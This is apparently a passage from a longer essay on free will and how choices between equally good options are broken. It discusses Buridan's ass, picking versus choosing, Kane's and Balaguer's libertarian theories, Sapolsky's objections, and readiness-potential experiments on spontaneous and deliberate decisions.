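A hungry donkey stands halfway between two equal piles of hay. If it could only move towards the pile it had more reason to prefer, it would starve. Philosophers call the animal Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although the example does not occur in his surviving works. According to The Information Philosopher, a website about the free will debate, most medieval scholars thought that the donkey would starve, but that a person in the same position could use a God-given freedom to take one pile anyway.

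A real donkey would eat, because either pile is far better than starving. It lacks only a reason to go left rather than right. A fly at its ear or a little more weight on one leg can settle which way it goes, though neither is a reason to prefer that pile. This would happen even if the donkey were completely determined, because its reasons can be equal without its brain being evenly balanced. A perfect tie between someone's reasons is therefore no evidence that their choice was undetermined.

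### Picking and choosing

"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons, from picking, which people do when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans may have chosen to buy soup, but can only pick a can. She thought that picking was pervasive, and that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose every time. Sunstein says in *Picking vs. Choosing* that the 1977 paper essentially shaped his entire career as a legal scholar.

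Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, separates picking from what he calls torn decisions. In a torn decision, someone has reasons for two or more options, has no conscious belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. The shopper doesn't feel torn about the cans, but someone with a good job offer in a city they dislike may feel torn until the deadline.

Ten cents off one can would settle the shopper's choice, but an extra hundred dollars a year would probably leave the job candidate as torn as before. The options in a torn decision can therefore seem evenly matched without having exactly the same value. Kane and Balaguer are interested in torn decisions, but what a person controls is easier to see in a simple pick.

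### Four ways to break a tie

Suppose that Christian List likes tea and coffee equally this morning and has plenty of both. He could break the tie in any of these ways:

| Method | How it works | Does the past settle the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Tea on odd dates, coffee on even ones | Yes |
| Pseudorandom number | A formula on his phone produces a number, and he has tea if it is below one half | Yes, given the seed |
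| Coin | Heads for tea, tails for coffee | Yes, if Newtonian mechanics governs the toss |
| Geiger counter | Coffee if the counter clicks within ten seconds, otherwise tea | No, if quantum chances are objective |

The Geiger counter gives even odds if it averages 4.16 clicks a minute, because the chance of ten seconds without a click is then e^(−4.16/6), or one half.

With each method, List controls which options are live, in this case tea and coffee but not beer. He also decides to use the method, which is sensible if more thought would take time and gain him nothing. He could change the odds of the random methods, such as by giving tea a two-in-three chance. He can also ignore the result. If the coin lands on tea and he feels disappointed, he has probably discovered that he wanted coffee and that there was no tie.

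He normally doesn't control which drink he gets. But if he knows that today is the fifth when he adopts the rule about dates, he knows the rule will give him tea, so adopting it amounts to picking tea. The same applies to the formula if he has already worked out the number. He can never have this kind of control with the Geiger counter, because nobody can work out whether an undetermined click will come. Real chance therefore gives him less control over the result than a determined method can.

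People sometimes have good reasons to let chance decide. A parent who tosses a coin for the last slice of cake can't favour either child, and a footballer who aims penalties at random gives the goalkeeper no habit to exploit. A pseudorandom formula, whose output is fixed by its starting seed, works as well for both purposes as a Geiger counter detecting radioactive decay, as long as nobody knows the seed.

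No method gets rid of picking altogether. List could equally well have adopted the opposite rule, with tea on even dates. If he tosses a coin to choose between the two rules, he still has to decide which rule heads stands for. At some point he has only his own brain to break the tie.

### When one option is better

Ties are unusual in that chance can settle them without working against anyone's reasons. A simple formula shows what happens when the reasons are unequal. Let *d* be the difference in value between two options and *T* the amount of noise in the decision. The chance of taking the better option is

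1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

This is also the rule by which a language model turns the scores of two words into probabilities, with *T* as the temperature.

| Noise | Chance of A when A and B are equal | Chance of A when A is better by 1 | Chance of A when B is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 | 50% | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| T = 1 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| T = 10 | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

In a tie, the amount of noise doesn't affect the odds. When A is better, more noise brings the odds closer to even. The last two columns show how much the choice depends on the reasons. With little noise, reversing the reasons almost certainly reverses what the person does. With *T* at 10, it changes the chance of A by only five percentage points, so the person is almost as likely to choose A when B is better.

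Balaguer agrees that chance is unwelcome when one option is clearly better. A review of his 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of Brandy, who much prefers beef to the salmon and the mushrooms on the menu. Balaguer says that even libertarians should want her preferences to determine her order, because otherwise she might order something against her wishes. This is a good reason for libertarians to look for freedom in torn decisions instead, but in those decisions the person's reasons can't explain why they choose one option over another.

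### Kane's two efforts

Kane thinks free will depends on where a person's character and purposes come from. In his essay *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, he argues that someone is ultimately responsible for an act only if they are responsible for whatever sufficiently explains it. If their character explains the act, they must be partly responsible for that character through earlier acts. The chain of responsibility would go back forever unless some of those earlier acts had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these self-forming actions.

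Kane does not require every free act to be undetermined. When Martin Luther broke with the Church in Rome, he reportedly said that he could do no other. Kane accepts that this might have been literally true and that Luther might still have been responsible, provided that earlier struggles that could have gone either way had shaped his character.

Kane also denies that an open future is enough. He imagines a world in which God sets everybody's purposes, but undetermined nervous twitches sometimes spoil what people do. An assassin aims at the prime minister, twitches and kills an aide. The assassin could have done otherwise, but nobody in that world can *will* otherwise, and people depart from their purposes only by accident. Kane concludes that in a self-forming action the person must be able to act voluntarily, intentionally and rationally whichever option they take.

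Kane's best-known example is meant to satisfy this condition. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She has moral reasons to stop and help, but her ambition gives her reasons to keep walking. Kane supposes that she tries to make both choices at once and that each effort interferes with the other. The conflict creates unstable activity in her brain, which magnifies undetermined events in her neurons, so nothing determines beforehand which effort will succeed.

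If the assassin had hit the prime minister despite the risk of a twitch, he would have been responsible, because he would have succeeded in what he was trying to do. Kane says the businesswoman is responsible for the same reason, since whether she stops or walks on, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. By choosing, she also makes one set of reasons prevail, and so helps to form her character.

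Critics have complained that it is irrational to try to do two incompatible things at once, and that people don't notice themselves doing it. Kane later changed the theory so that the woman tries to make only one of the choices, against the resistance of her other motives. This removes the double effort, but if she is trying only to help and her other motives prevail, she has failed, so walking on is no longer her own achievement in the way that helping would have been.

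*Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* raises a different difficulty, which is that self-forming choices may happen tacitly and in the background. People would then not normally notice them, which would undermine their control over how they form themselves even if the indeterminism did not.

The comparison with the assassin also supports less than Kane needs. The assassin has one aim, so hitting the target shows some control over the result. The businesswoman has two, and one of them is bound to succeed. Similarly, somebody who bets on both red and black at roulette is trying to win each bet, and on nearly every spin wins one of them on purpose, but has no control over which. Kane can reply that nobody controls a choice before making it, because that would mean having already chosen. This is true, but the businesswoman also needs some control at the moment of choice, and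 her two efforts and all her motives are present whichever way it goes.

The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects that Kane's model provides no more control than compatibilists already allow. The Information Philosopher answers that the businesswoman controls which actions she considers, and that she can take responsibility for either because she has excellent reasons for both. But List had this much control when he used the Geiger counter, since he chose which drinks to consider and could take responsibility for either. The reply therefore does not answer Clarke's objection.

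### Balaguer's argument that nothing else made the choice

Balaguer's theory doesn't require two efforts. In his example, Ralph is torn between chocolate pie and apple pie, and orders chocolate. Balaguer calls such a decision wholly undetermined at the moment of choice if, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature, Ralph is about equally likely to choose either pie, and nothing else significantly influences which one he takes. The past may still have determined that Ralph would be torn, that he would order one of these two pies, and that the odds would be even.

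Balaguer argues as follows:

1. Ralph's choice was conscious, intentional and purposeful.
2. It came from his conscious reasons and thoughts, which caused it without determining it.
3. Nothing outside those reasons and thoughts had a significant influence on which pie he chose, so the conscious choice itself settled the matter.
4. Ralph therefore made the choice and nothing made him choose as he did, which seems to be enough for him to have controlled it.

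Libertarians usually try to show that an undetermined choice *could* be under the agent's control. Balaguer makes the bolder claim that an undetermined torn decision *would* be, so whether people have libertarian freedom depends on what happens in their neurons. He thinks nobody has good evidence either way, and that people can no more tell from a feeling of freedom whether physics is indeterministic than how many planets orbit Alpha Centauri.

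The obvious objection is that quantum events in Ralph's brain made the choice, and nobody controls such events. Moore discusses a version of this called the luck objection. He argues that nobody controls whether an atom in remote space decayed billions of years ago, or where an electron on Earth is today. Particles in a brain follow the same laws, he says, and a person who has no control over a cause has none over its effect. Moore concludes that neither Balaguer nor Kane answers the objection satisfactorily, though he sees promise in one interpretation of Kane.

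Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, replies that the quantum events were parts of the decision, not earlier events that caused it. When a baseball breaks a window, it is correct to say either that the ball broke it or that the ball's particles did. Similarly, if a conscious decision is an event in the brain, it is made up of smaller physical events, and saying that those events determined the choice is another way of saying that the decision did.

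This answers the objection that something other than the decision settled which pie Ralph ordered, but it doesn't yet show that Ralph controlled the decision. The click of a Geiger counter is also made up of smaller events and settles which possible outcome happens, yet the counter doesn't control anything. Unlike the counter, Ralph is conscious and has reasons, but his reasons supported both pies equally.

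Balaguer considers a related objection from Derk Pereboom, who doubts that people have free will. The objection is that if nothing caused the choice to be chocolate rather than apple, then Ralph didn't cause that either, and so he didn't control it. Balaguer replies that one kind of control requires the agent to cause the result and another does not. He claims only that Ralph has the second kind and that it is worth wanting. He thinks that which kind counts as "control" depends on what ordinary speakers mean by the word.

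There is also a substantive question of whether Ralph is better off if his choice is undetermined. Balaguer says that indeterminism keeps out a hidden outside influence at the moment of choice, which would destroy control. He doesn't say that indeterminism produces control. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a compatibilist, thinks Balaguer makes a good case that people control undetermined torn decisions as much as decisions that their reasons determine, but doubts the stronger claim that a torn decision would involve less control if it were determined.

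Suppose a faint smell of chocolate from the kitchen determines Ralph's choice without his noticing. He doesn't control the smell. If an undetermined event in his brain determines the choice instead, he doesn't control whether that event favours chocolate or apple, so it is hard to see what he gains. He would gain something if the restaurant had released the smell on purpose, because the undetermined event would then stop somebody else from controlling his choice, but tossing a coin would do that equally well.

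### Balaguer and Sapolsky

Balaguer's 2025 paper was part of a symposium on *Determined* (2023), in which the biologist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will. Balaguer says the book refutes only a kind of freedom that nobody has believed in or should want, one in which no past event influences which option a person selects. People have good reason to want their choices to reflect what they have learned from parents, teachers and friends.

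He also rejects Sapolsky's suggestion that quantum indeterminacy averages out below the scale of a neuron. If any quantum events are undetermined, so are some large-scale events, such as the readings of the instruments that measure them. Balaguer thinks the firing of neurons may be another example, because neuroscience describes it using probabilities. As with ion channels, however, those probabilities may reflect determined thermal motion.

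Sapolsky's *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025) replies that even one perfectly torn decision, free of hidden influences, would prove that free will exists, but that no organism can make one. Biologists keep finding causes that people had not suspected. After a miserable day, for example, stress hormones make people more averse to risk, so someone who had planned to try a new ice cream may order the usual chocolate. Sapolsky thinks Balaguer is giving the name "free will" to what science has not yet explained, and adds that randomness would be as poor a basis for a moral compass as ignorance.

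Part of this reply doesn't count against Balaguer's view. He defines a torn decision by how it feels, so a decision with a hidden cause can still be torn, though it isn't wholly undetermined. He accepts that the past influences torn decisions, that it may determine that a person is torn, and that hidden causes settle many of these decisions. He denies only that there is good evidence that they settle all of them. Balaguer claims only that the question is open, so Sapolsky can't refute him by asking for proof that undetermined decisions occur.

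Sapolsky's examples make Balaguer's condition look hard to meet. The condition requires that nothing outside a person's conscious reasons significantly influence the choice at the moment it is made, but smells, hormones and habits are always present. If these influences moved Ralph's odds from 50–50 to 70–30, Balaguer would call him partly free. Sapolsky's remark about randomness is more serious, because it would still apply if every hidden influence disappeared.

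### Chance in what comes to mind

Chance could also enter a decision earlier, by affecting what a person thinks of. In a 1978 essay, "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want", Daniel Dennett proposed a two-stage model like the one Brembs later applied to animals. In Dennett's version, a partly undetermined process first brings considerations to mind. The person then rejects the irrelevant ones and decides by weighing the rest.

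In Dennett's example, someone is choosing between a post at the University of Chicago and one at Swarthmore College. Suppose the person gives Chicago 5 points for better research facilities, but takes off 4 for leaving friends and 3 for the winters. The total is −2, which favours Swarthmore. But the person also has a sister in Chicago, which would add 3 points, and there is a 60% chance of remembering this before the deadline. If the person remembers, the total is +1 and the choice is Chicago. The future is open, with a 60% chance of Chicago, but either way the decision follows from the reasons the person has considered.

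Like Potter and Mitchell's account of Alice, the model rules out a sudden reversal after careful thought. It also suits creative work, where an unexpected idea can be valuable and judgement can discard bad ones. In 1995 Alfred Mele developed a similar model, in which chance affects which of a person's beliefs come to mind, while the step from judgement to action can be determined.

The drawback of this model is that only one decision is possible once the considerations have come to mind, whereas many libertarians want the choice to be open at the moment it is made. Some luck also remains, because the person doesn't control whether the sister comes to mind. Balaguer calls such views deliberative libertarianism. He says that neither Dennett nor Mele endorsed the view, that he knows of nobody else who has, and that it has serious problems.

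The person can reduce this luck, and so gain more control, by thinking for longer. If they have a 60% chance of remembering the sister each evening, and the evenings are independent, their chance of remembering her at least once in three evenings is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. As a compatibilist, Dennett did not think the chance had to be real, and he later argued that a pseudorandom process would work just as well.

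A two-stage model can't break a tie. If the considerations for Chicago and Swarthmore turn out to balance, weighing them doesn't favour either one, and the person is back in the position of Buridan's ass.

### Noise before a spontaneous movement

Experiments give some idea of how brains break ties. About a second or more before people make a spontaneous movement, electrodes on the scalp begin to register a slow build-up of voltage called the readiness potential. In Libet's experiments, it started at least 300 milliseconds before people reported an urge to move, and many took this as a sign that the brain had already decided unconsciously.

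Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of the build-up is accumulated noise. Their 16 subjects watched a clock hand, waited at least three seconds, and then pressed a button whenever they liked, without planning the moment. Their model is a version of the running-total model of decisions that Potter and Mitchell cite, with a leak added and a single threshold for moving. At each small time step Δt, the total *x* changes by

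(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, *k* is a leak that pulls the total back down, *c* is the strength of the noise, and ξ is a fresh random number. Since the task doesn't require a movement at any particular moment, the push is weak. The push brings the total near the threshold, and a random fluctuation carries it across.

On this model, the slow build-up results from how researchers average their recordings. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it, which leaves out fluctuations that never reached the threshold. Averaging only the stretches of a random series that end at a high point would likewise produce a climb towards that point, although nothing was steering the series there.

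Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before pressing. With the same parameters, the model closely reproduced the average voltage from 3 to 0.15 seconds before the press in the 14 subjects with a clear readiness potential (r² = 0.96).

They also tested a new prediction, that if the total is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest to an interruption when the total is already near the threshold. In 150 further trials, a click sometimes interrupted the subjects, who then had to press as quickly as possible. In the half-second before the click, the voltage differed in the expected direction between the fastest and slowest thirds of responses. The subjects could not predict the click, so they could not have been preparing for it, and the team excluded the 4% of trials in which subjects said they had been about to move anyway.

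On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the press, close to when subjects said they felt the urge (on average, 152 milliseconds before the press). The readiness potential would then not reveal an earlier unconscious decision. Schurger and colleagues say their study shows that this is possible but does not prove it.

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what a conscious decision to move *now* could contribute if the total crosses the threshold at random. It may contribute little to the exact timing. But the subjects had decided to take part, to press this button and to leave open when to press it, much as List decided to let a device select his drink.

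*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who could choose when to skip a wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of action, but more so before the self-initiated ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise fell systematically before people acted, which suggests a consistent process of preparation as well as random fluctuation. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) revised the model to use noise in which each value depends on earlier ones, as it does in real brains. Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects, according to *Probing for intentions* (2025).

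None of these studies bears on determinism because, as with the flies' turns, the fluctuations could come from objective chance or from determined chaos.

### Decisions with and without consequences

Pressing a button at an arbitrary moment is a typical pick. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) examined whether decisions that people make for reasons look the same in the brain as picks do. Their subjects first rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they wanted to support them. They then saw the organisations' causes in pairs and pressed a left or right key, 360 times in all. In deliberate trials, subjects chose which organisation might receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both might receive $500 whichever key the subject pressed. A lottery at the end determined which donations the researchers made.

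The team analysed data from 18 people. The last column below shows the ratio of value gap to noise, d/T, at which the formula for unequal reasons gives the observed agreement.

| Decision | Difference in ratings | Average time | Agreement with earlier ratings | Implied d/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 4 points or more | 2.13 s | 99% | 4.6 |
| Deliberate, hard | 1 point | 2.52 s | 83% | 1.6 |
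| Arbitrary, easy | 4 points or more | 0.98 s | 54% | 0.2 |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1 point | 1.00 s | 49% | About 0 |

The implied ratios are only rough, because they average over people and pairs, and some disagreements may come from careless ratings or changed minds. Still, people clearly followed their preferences when the key mattered, more reliably when those preferences were strong, and pressed almost at random when the key didn't matter.

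The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary decisions and was absent, or at least much weaker, before the deliberate ones. For arbitrary decisions, 14 of the 18 people had a significant downward trend in voltage during the last second, compared with 5 for deliberate decisions. It is less certain that the signal was completely absent before deliberate decisions, because one of the team's statistical analyses was inconclusive. Longer deliberation times didn't seem to explain the difference, which remained when the team compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones.

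Maoz and colleagues explained the results with a race between two running totals, one for each key. In the easy deliberate trials, the push towards the preferred organisation was much stronger than the push towards the other (0.23 against 0.06), and the noise was low (0.08). In the easy arbitrary trials, the pushes were nearly equal (0.24 and 0.21) and the noise was higher (0.22). In the model, the deliberate and arbitrary races happen in different parts of the brain, and only the noisier, arbitrary race lies under the electrode that records the readiness potential. The team does not claim that only this model would fit. They also did not show that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate decisions, and they expect that other, still unidentified brain activity precedes those decisions too.

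The results make it risky to draw conclusions about important choices from experiments on picking, and they give little support to the idea that noise settles decisions people care about. Balaguer (2018) had argued in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* that no scientific findings give good reason to reject libertarian freedom. These results do not refute him, because the experiment did not test torn decisions. Even in the hard deliberate trials, one organisation had a slightly higher rating, and people chose it 83% of the time.

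A closer test would use real money and pairs of causes between which people felt torn. If they chose each cause about half the time and no hidden influence explained the pattern, the result would fit Balaguer's hypothesis. It would fit equally well with the hypothesis that deterministic noise in their brains broke every tie.
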